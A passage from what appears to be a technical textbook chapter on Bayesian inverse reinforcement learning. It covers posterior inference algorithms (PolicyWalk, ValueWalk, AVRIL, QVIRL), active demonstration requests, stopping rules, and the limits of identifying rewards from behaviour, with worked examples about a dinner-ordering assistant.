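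Suppose the dinner assistant watches the user order, with $\beta = 2$. Each dinner stands alone, so the Q-value of a dish is just what it is worth to the user. A user who likes spice picks the spicy dish with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^{1.3}) \approx 0.67$, and one who does not picks it with probability $1/(1 + e^{1.3}) \approx 0.21$. One spicy order therefore moves the belief from 0.60 to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.668}{0.6 \times 0.668 + 0.4 \times 0.214} \approx 0.82.$$

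| What the user ordered | Belief that the user likes spice |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 |
| Spicy | 0.82 |
| Spicy twice | 0.94 |
| Plain | 0.39 |
| One of each | 0.66 |

After one spicy order and one plain order, the belief that the user likes spice is slightly above the prior. A user who likes spice loses 0.35 by ordering plain, while a user who dislikes it loses 0.65 by ordering spicy, so a mistaken spicy order is less likely than a mistaken plain one.

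Watching an unreliable user also helps the assistant less. If the assistant sees one order and then orders for the user, the average value of the dinner it orders rises from 0.65 to about 0.73, compared with 0.86 for a user who always picks the dish they like better. At $\beta = 10$, a single spicy order would move the belief to 0.999, so an assistant that overestimates $\beta$ becomes overconfident.

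### Acting on the average reward

Suppose the assistant will get no more evidence. Ramachandran and Amir prove that its best policy is then the optimal policy for the posterior mean of the reward function. The reason is that the expected return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, where the weight $w^\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits the policy makes to $s$. These weights depend on the dynamics and the policy but not on $\theta$, so

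$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi_\theta \mid D\right] = \sum_s w^\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(s) \mid D\right].$$

The agent therefore has to solve only one planning problem, using the average reward in each state. After one spicy order, the spicy dish has a mean value of 0.82, which is more than 0.65, so the assistant orders it.

The theorem is stated for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states, but the argument supports it only for their sum. A designer who cares most about the worst starting state needs to know more about the posterior than its mean, as does an agent that can still gather evidence.

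The mean is usually a better summary than the most probable reward function, since the posterior tends to have several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell (2000), which amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a particular prior when the expert is perfect and fully observed. In random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered the reward more accurately and lost less return. One simulated expert had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the method tolerated at least these departures.

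### A planning problem for every candidate

In a task with many steps, the agent has to solve an MDP to find $Q_\theta$ for each $\theta$ it considers. This is easy for a short list of candidates. But if $\theta$ contains a separate reward for each state, the space of candidates has as many dimensions as there are states.

Ramachandran and Amir explore this space with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move through the candidates and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes a small change to the current reward function and computes the new Q-values. It always accepts the change if the new posterior density is higher than the old one, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. The intractable denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio. A small change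 in reward seldom changes the optimal policy much, so PolicyWalk can usually start from the old policy and update it in a few steps.

For a uniform prior over a sufficiently narrow range of rewards, they prove that the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on $\theta$. Leaving out the denominator can change the inference considerably. In the dish example, a plain order would no longer help distinguish the two kinds of user, because plain food is worth 0.65 to both. Later methods keep the denominator.

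PolicyWalk still has to do some planning while it runs. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that finding the Q-values in a complex environment means training a neural network, which can take hours, and MCMC would need to do this thousands of times.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by reversing the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and works out the reward function that they imply:

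$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose an action has a Q-value of 8 and leads to a state where the best action has a Q-value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the first action must be $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$. ValueWalk computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the reward, with a correction for the change of variables. This calculation has a usable gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to propose candidates that are far from the current one but still plausible.

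Bajgar and colleagues measured the time each method took to produce one effective sample, a count that allows for the similarity of successive samples:

| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo alone made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and starting from Q-values made it another 24 times faster. ValueWalk can also handle continuous states, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train on three standard control tasks.

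### Fitting the posterior with a network

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They choose a simple family of distributions and adjust its parameters until it approximates the posterior, as VariBAD does for its task variable. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for the reward, which define an approximate posterior $q(R)$, and the other outputs a single estimate of the Q-values. For demonstrated steps from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, training maximises

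$$\sum \Big[ \log p_Q(a \mid s) - \text{KL}\left(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\right) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big) \Big],$$

where $p_Q$ is the Boltzmann formula applied to the estimated Q-values. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the person's actions, and the second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third ties that distribution to the reward implied by the Q-values, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Since both networks learn at once, AVRIL never has to solve a separate planning problem. It needed one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours, although ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations.

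Chan and van der Schaar also applied AVRIL to intensive-care records, where it predicted clinicians' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods they tested. The records contain no true reward to compare with the inferred one, so this accuracy does not establish that AVRIL inferred what the clinicians were trying to achieve.

AVRIL is fast partly because it ignores uncertainty about the Q-values. It ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of them, and this distribution is usually too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) addresses this with QVIRL, which fits a normal distribution over the Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, a list of numbers that determines how strongly this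 Q-value correlates with others. The correlations matter because a person's choices depend only on differences between Q-values. Adding 5 to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the agent may know which action is best while being very unsure of the values themselves.

Deriving the rewards requires the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, which does not have a normal distribution even if each Q-value does. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. A second approximation gives the average Boltzmann probability of an action over the uncertain Q-values. Training then minimises

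$$-\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log p(a \mid s) + \text{KL}\left(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\right),$$

which balances fit to the demonstrations against distance from the prior, and again avoids repeated planning.

### How well the 2026 method works

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld as the reference for the true posterior. A 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. The returns below are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

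| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return from planning with the mean reward | Return from cautious planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

QVIRL's intervals are about the right width, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. Planning with AVRIL's mean reward did worse than acting at random. QVIRL's posterior still differs from the reference, ValueWalk's. On a scale from 0 to 1, QVIRL's predictions of the expert's actions were an average distance of 0.21 from ValueWalk's, only somewhat closer than AVRIL's at 0.25.

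The cautious policies maximise the average return over the worst tenth of the reward functions in each method's posterior. For QVIRL, this raised the return in the worst tenth of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, measured on ValueWalk's posterior, and lowered the true return by about four points. Bajgar and colleagues think QVIRL estimates the tails of the posterior less accurately than the mean.

QVIRL also works on much larger problems. In a lunar lander simulator and a highway driving task, it reached expert-like performance from fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. It is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to train from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that estimates a single set of Q-values.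 QVIRL gave much higher probabilities than IQ-Learn to expert actions not seen in training.

No reference posterior exists for the Atari games, so we cannot tell whether QVIRL's uncertainty about rewards is as accurate there as in the gridworlds. In both settings the expert was a program that followed the Boltzmann formula, so the results apply to people whose behavior the likelihood describes correctly.

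### Choosing which demonstration to request

People have limited time to give demonstrations, and the ones they happen to give may miss the situations where the agent is most uncertain. An agent can instead choose a starting situation $x$ and request a demonstration $\tau$ from there. A standard criterion for choosing $x$ is expected information gain (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty about $\theta$:

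$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[H(\theta \mid D, \tau)\right].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally probable. An equivalent form is

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid \theta, x}\left[\log p(\tau \mid \theta, x) - \log p(\tau \mid x, D)\right].$$

This form is easier to compute because the agent does not have to compute a new posterior for every demonstration it might see. Instead, it draws a $\theta$ from its current posterior, simulates a demonstration, and compares the demonstration's probability under that $\theta$ with its probability averaged over the posterior.

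At the prior of 0.6, the dinner assistant's uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and watching one order removes 0.15 bits on average. If it instead watched the user choose between two plain dishes that everyone likes equally, the choice would be as unpredictable as a coin flip and would carry no information about spice. A rule that requests the least predictable choice would still select this menu, because the choice between the two plain dishes has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, while the choice between spicy and plain has slightly less.

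Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same fault in a rule that Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023. They tested it in a gridworld with a jail that the expert could never leave. Every action in the jail had the same effect, so the expert's actions there were completely unpredictable. With this rule, the learner requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing useful. When it chose requests by information gain instead, it reached an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

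Information about $\theta$ can be useless for choosing an action. After one spicy order, watching a second reduces the assistant's uncertainty about $\theta$ by another 0.09 bits on average. But even if the second order is plain, the assistant's belief only falls to 0.66, still above the 0.65 at which it would switch to plain food, so no single further observation can change its next order.

PAC-EIG, the main method in the 2025 paper, therefore measures information about the agent's possible mistakes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if the posterior probability that its regret is $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$. For each state and alternative action, PAC-EIG sorts how much better the alternative might be than the agent's own choice into three categories: zero, less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or at least that much. It then requests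 the demonstration that is expected to give the most information about these categories.

The comparison has to cover each action separately. Suppose the agent's current action is worth 0, and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the agent does not know which is which. Its regret is certainly 50, so a demonstration would provide no information about the total regret, but it could show the agent which action to take.

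Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck. As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, some state has a probability of at least $\delta/|S|$ that the agent's action there is seriously wrong. The agent always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a probability of at least $1/|A|$ that this action is right. An expert would behave differently in these two cases, which means that watching the expert in that state yields at least

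$$\text{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\left(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

of information on average. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations.

The bound is far too loose to predict how many demonstrations a person would have to give. With 100 states, 5 actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it comes to about nine trillion. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with these settings, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the agent expects to visit often met the PAC standard and reached zero regret after about 50 demonstrations of one action each. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did only about as well as information gain about the reward. Only two starting states were possible in this gridworld, so much of the grid hardly mattered.

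On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, both kinds of information gain beat most earlier rules and roughly matched one, ActiveVaR. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduced ActiveVaR, which requests a demonstration in the state from which the agent's policy has the highest value at risk (VaR), a high percentile of its loss under the posterior.

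ActiveVaR can request a demonstration from the wrong state when the potential loss comes from a later decision. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two decisions in a row. The first yields 2 or −2 depending on the action, the second yields 10 or −10, and the agent does not know which action is better in either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential loss is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR requests a demonstration of the first decision. This lowers the expected regret, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a demonstration of the second decision would have lowered it to 1.

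All these rules depend on a reasonable posterior. In the QVIRL tests, requests based on QVIRL's posterior worked nearly as well as those based on ValueWalk's, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. QVIRL also made active requests practical in the lunar lander simulator, where they clearly outperformed random ones.

An agent can also choose the dynamics, or how the environment responds to actions, under which the demonstrations are given. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a learner that picks from a finite set of dynamics to find a reward function that works under all of them. The learner first cycles through the set until its estimate is reliable, then requests demonstrations under the dynamics with the greatest information gain. After $n$ demonstrations, the error when the reward is transferred to any dynamics in the set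 is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the set's size. For dynamics outside the set, there may be an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives.

### Knowing when to stop

A posterior also lets the agent estimate how much it might lose by acting now. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

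1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the difference in return between its optimal policy and the agent's policy.
3. Sort these losses.
4. Read off a high percentile as a bound on the loss.

With 1,000 samples, the natural estimate of the 95th percentile is the 950th smallest loss. Brown and Niekum use the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that sampling error has not made the estimate too low. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the real confidence may be lower.

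In the dish example, suppose the assistant will stop watching once the 95th percentile of its loss is zero. After two spicy orders it plans to order spicy, and there is a 6% chance that this loses 0.65. The 95th percentile is therefore 0.65, and the assistant keeps watching. A third spicy order raises the belief to 0.98, which gives the assistant the confidence it needs to stop. This observation could not have changed its next order, because even a plain one would have left the belief at 0.86.

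In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) turned this bound into a general stopping rule. They divide the loss by the gap between the optimal policy and a random one, so that a user can set the limit as a percentage. A robot with a limit of 30% stops when it is 95% confident that its loss is no more than 30% of that gap. They compared the rule with two simpler ones, which stop when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations or when it agrees with a held-out set of demonstrations.

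In two simulated tasks with discrete states, the Bayesian rule was almost always right about whether the robot had seen enough demonstrations, and it needed at least 25% fewer of them than the held-out test. The rule that stops when the policy stays unchanged often stopped earlier but was much less accurate, since several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. Letting the robot choose its demonstrations with ActiveVaR reduced the number needed by a further 13%. Older guarantees that do not use a posterior would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations for a 10% limit.

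The rule still worked when the demonstrator made some mistakes. Until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal, the robot wrongly declared in fewer than 5% of cases that it had seen enough. Beyond that, errors became more common, because the posterior can become narrow around the wrong reward and the rule has no other source of evidence.

Trinh and colleagues also tested the rules with 11 people, who taught a simulated robot in a gridworld and a driving task. The Bayesian rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for the other two. Participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Bayesian rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, perhaps because people chose more informative examples than the simulations' random ones. About 14% of their demonstrations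 in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, even though some participants had designed the reward function themselves.

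## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A robot that learns by watching a person can infer the wrong objective even with an exact posterior and unlimited demonstrations. Several reward functions may predict the same behaviour, the robot may have a wrong model of how the person chooses, or its prior may leave out the true objective. More demonstrations of the same kind solve none of these problems, and with a wrong model or prior they can make the robot more confident in a false conclusion.

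### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose a user leaves the house and can turn left, towards a curry house, or right, into a dead end. The meal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so turning left has a value of 0.9 and turning right has a value of 0. Another reward function might give 0.9 for the left turn itself and nothing for the meal. Both turns would have the same values as before, so the user would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The same is true for any number $c$ if the reward is $0.9c$ for turning left and $1 - c$ for the meal.

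These rewards differ by potential-based shaping. To shape a reward, we pick a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, with zero for states that end the episode, and set

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on average when it enters a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ when it leaves. These terms cancel after discounting, except for one that depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. In the example, $\Phi$ is $c$ at the curry house and zero elsewhere.

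Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity each type of evidence leaves. They let the reward also depend on the next state. Unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person with a known $\beta$ then determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but preserves their average for each state and action, so a transition that never happens can have any reward.

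The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. On the original street, every value of $c$ sends the agent left. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The agent can therefore learn everything it needs to act well in that environment from unlimited Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, even if it starts from a new state. A person who never makes mistakes reveals less, because their behaviour shows which policy is best but not how the others compare. That comparison matters if the agent cannot carry out the best policy.

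This becomes a problem when the dynamics change, for example if the curry house moves so that a right turn leads to it and a left turn leads to the dead end. Under the reward with parameter $c$, turning left is worth $0.9c$ and turning right is worth $0.9(1-c)$, so the agent reaches the curry house only if $c$ is below 0.5. An agent that has learned $c = 1$ always turns left into the dead end. Making the reward depend on the next state does not help by itself, because the demonstrations never show anyone reaching the curry house by turning right and so don't constrain the reward for doing so.

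Many methods choose one reward from the ambiguous set by a fixed rule. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a Bayesian method instead keeps a distribution over all of them. With a uniform prior on $c$ between 0 and 1, the belief is still uniform after a thousand demonstrations on the old street, and the two turns on the new street are equally good under the reward averaged over this belief. The agent can't determine which turn to take, but it has enough information to detect this and request guidance.

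It could also watch the user on the new street. The real user prefers the right turn by 0.9, while the reward with parameter $c$ implies a preference of $0.9(1 - 2c)$, so only $c = 0$ fits. Changing the people someone interacts with can help in a similar way. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies players who care about each other's rewards as well as their own. A player's partners affect what happens after each of the player's actions, so new partners change the dynamics the player faces. If the players are in equilibrium and the learner sees each of them in two groups with sufficiently different dynamics, it can determine each player's own reward up to a constant.

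When new environments are unavailable, the learner can make assumptions about the structure of the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each step can have its own potential. They choose the reward that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest underlying features. In a 5-by-5 gridworld, they learned a reward under the few-features assumption and then used it in versions with new walls or "sticky" cells. They scored each resulting policy by the average log-likelihood it gave to the true optimal agent's behaviour. Their policy scored −1.252 with walls (best possible −1.250) and −1.244 with sticky cells (best possible −1.222). Two earlier methods scored between −1.28 and −1.35.

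These results used the expert's exact policy. In a separate test of the assumption that the reward changes only a few times, the reward changed five times. The algorithm found only about one of the changes from 200,000 sampled trajectories, and it needed 8 million to find all five reliably.

A structural assumption can also leave the ambiguity in place or resolve it wrongly. On the street with the curry house, a preference for few non-zero rewards leaves both $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ possible, and these give opposite advice after the move. Assuming that rewards depend only on where the user is would single out $c = 0$, which would be wrong for a user who simply enjoys walking down the left-hand road.

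### An unreliable user

The dinner assistant has to assume a value for $\beta$, the user's reliability. Suppose the real value is 0.5. A user who likes spice then orders it 54% of the time, and one who dislikes it orders it 42% of the time. An assistant that assumes $\beta = 5$ expects these rates to be 85% and 4%. The table shows this assistant's belief that the user likes spice, starting from 0.60. It also shows the beliefs of an assistant that knows the true $\beta$ and of one that initially considers 0.5 and 5 equally likely.

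| What the user ordered | Assuming β = 0.5 | Assuming β = 5 | Inferring β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy once | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Spicy 10 times, plain 14 times | 0.41 | 0.996 | 0.41 |

The second row is typical of a user who dislikes spice. The assistant with the wrong $\beta$ becomes almost certain that the user likes spice, and further orders would strengthen this belief. It expects someone who dislikes spice to order it so rarely that it treats each spicy order as strong evidence of liking spice. Its belief that the user likes spice rises over time if more than 37% of the orders are spicy.

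A wrong $\beta$ can make the dinner assistant order the wrong dish because the assistant considers only two values for the spicy dish, 1 and 0. Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner can choose rewards of any size and has unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ does not affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. The Boltzmann formula depends only on $\beta$ times the differences in value, so such a learner, if it assumes ten times the true $\beta$, will infer differences a tenth of their true size. It would value the spicy dish at 0.585 instead of 0, still below the plain dish's 0.65, and would order correctly. But it would underestimate how much the user minds a bad dinner, and would ask fewer questions than it should.

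Inferring $\beta$ together with the objective works well here. After 24 orders, the assistant in the last column assigns $\beta = 5$ a probability below one in 100,000, because a user that reliable would almost never mix the dishes so evenly. But after a single order, it has little evidence about reliability and still overestimates the probability that the user likes spice.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

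We could go further and let the assistant learn everything about how the user chooses. Suppose it considers $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = -2$ equally likely, where a negative value describes someone who tends to choose what they like less. A spicy order could then come from a user with $\beta = 2$ who likes spice or one with $\beta = -2$ who dislikes it. Averaged over the two values of $\beta$, the probability of a spicy order is 0.5 for either taste, so the assistant's belief stays at 0.60.

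Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can learn nothing about a person's reward function from their policy without assumptions about how they plan. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Whatever policy an observer without assumptions about the planner then follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret.

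A natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair contains enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But three useless pairs are about that simple:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does;
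- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

An agent that adopted the first reward would have no reason to prefer any action. The second would make it copy the person, including all their mistakes, and the third would make it avoid whatever the person does. A preference for simplicity also cannot separate any sensible pair $(p, R)$ from its negative, which combines the reward $-R$ with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. The two pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment, so the new street that resolved the shaping ambiguity would not help distinguish them.

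The proof depends on the programming language. An artificial language could give the true pair a very short program, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which basic operations, such as negating a reward, take little code. They only conjecture that the true pair is substantially more complex than the useless ones. In support, they point to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

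They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. Even a weak assumption can help a lot. If the dinner assistant gives $\beta = 2$ a probability of 0.9 and $\beta = -2$ a probability of 0.1, one spicy order moves its belief to 0.78, compared with 0.82 if it were sure that $\beta = 2$. All practical methods make some assumption of this kind, so it is more useful to ask how accurate the assumption has to be.

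### How accurate the model has to be

How accurate the model of the demonstrator must be depends on what the agent needs to know. Skalse and Abate consider a learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function. If the learner only has to find an optimal policy for the same environment, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. If it has to rank all policies correctly, the model still works when $\beta$ is wrong, but not when anything else is. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour fails under any error, even when the learner only needs an optimal policy.

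None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that small errors in either can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, though in 2022 they had presumed that the resulting errors would be similarly small. They measure the error with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can exceed any value below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

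The street with the curry house shows how this can happen. With $c = -1000$, the reward is −900 for turning left and 1,001 for the meal. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the left turn is worth $-900 + 900.9 = 0.9$, as it should be. But if $\gamma$ is really 0.89, the left turn is worth $-900 + 890.89 = -9.11$, and the dead end looks better. A small error in $\gamma$ has a large effect because $\gamma$ multiplies a large potential.

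They also show that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward. Someone who prefers spicy food by 0.001 and someone who prefers plain food by 0.001 order almost identically, but their rewards rank the dishes in opposite ways. The distance ignores the size of a reward, so it treats this reversal as the largest possible error, even though serving the wrong dish would lower the user's reward by only 0.001. Their theorems don't establish how often such large errors occur. A prior that makes rewards like −900 and 1,001 implausible would rule out the discount example, but it would help only if it did not also rule out the true reward.

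Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They study learners that return the single best-fitting $\theta$. Their negative result is that, for any demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's but leads the learner to a badly wrong $\theta$. They consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the person's behaviour has to be changed at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

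Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of $\theta$, with a constant $\kappa > 0$ that measures the curvature. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in $\theta$ is then at most $2/\kappa$ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, so a better model of the person gives a smaller bound on the error.

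They also bound this divergence for a person with a different discount factor, but the bound is loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9, while the divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that guesses uniformly among the five is only 1.6.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the model got worse. Some simulated people in a gridworld underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown $\theta$ was the position of the landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play misjudged the pad's position, but its estimate improved steadily as the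 researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

These experiments avoid the main difficulty in Skalse and Abate's theorems because $\theta$ is a single number in each, which excludes rewards like −900 for turning left. Skalse and Abate object that the positive result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody knows how often the concavity condition holds. Both papers are compatible with the view that inference is much less sensitive to errors in the model of the person when the family of rewards is small and well chosen. The experiment with real players also improved its model with those players' recorded behaviour, which a designer cannot do for a person the robot has not yet met.

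In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compare how much reward inference suffers from irrational behaviour and from misunderstanding that behaviour. They simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of each bias and once with a Boltzmann model. The wrong model did far more damage than the biases. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may go to a nearby reward because they do not notice a larger one further away. A learner using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger, whereas the correct model would leave its value undetermined.

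### Objectives outside the prior

A learner can have the right model of how people choose and still fail because its hypotheses leave out what this person wants. Suppose that a user values variety, so that a dish is worth 1 if it differs from last night's and 0 otherwise. The user alternates between spicy and plain. The assistant's only hypotheses are still "likes spice" and "does not", with $\beta = 2$. One order of each kind multiplies the odds in favour of "likes spice" by 1.32, so the probability it assigns to "likes spice" reaches 0.96 after 20 dinners and 0.997 after 40. It then orders spicy food every night, which is worth at most 1 to the user on the first night and 0 on every later night.

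Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other. As evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on whichever one gives the data the highest probability, even if that probability is low. After 40 dinners, a coin flip would give the user's orders 11 times the probability that "likes spice" does. A designer could use such a comparison as a warning, but could not see the problem from the belief of 0.997 alone. If the prior had given the variety hypothesis one chance in a thousand, its probability would have reached 0.998 after 20 dinners.

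One remedy is to enlarge the set of hypotheses. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) do this for rewards that depend on history in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. In one of their gridworlds, reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up coffee. They represent such rewards with a small machine that tracks the relevant past events, and search for the most probable machine given the expert's behaviour. In a version with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2, an agent using the inferred reward earned 2.0 on average, compared with 1.37 for the noisy expert it learned from.

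The larger set contains millions of candidate machines even for these small problems, and the method returns only the best one it finds, without a measure of uncertainty. The designer must specify the number of states in the machine and the possible reward values in advance, so the true objective can still be outside the set.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot that takes its designer's reward function literally has the narrowest possible prior, with a single hypothesis. Inverse reward design, the method that kept Alice's robot out of the lava, replaces this hypothesis with a posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $w$, and that the designer writes down weights $\tilde w$ with probability

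$$p(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would collect in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A written reward is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward in the environments the designer had in mind. If these contain no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the designer writes. The likelihood then doesn't depend on the true weight on lava, so the robot's belief about that weight stays at the prior.

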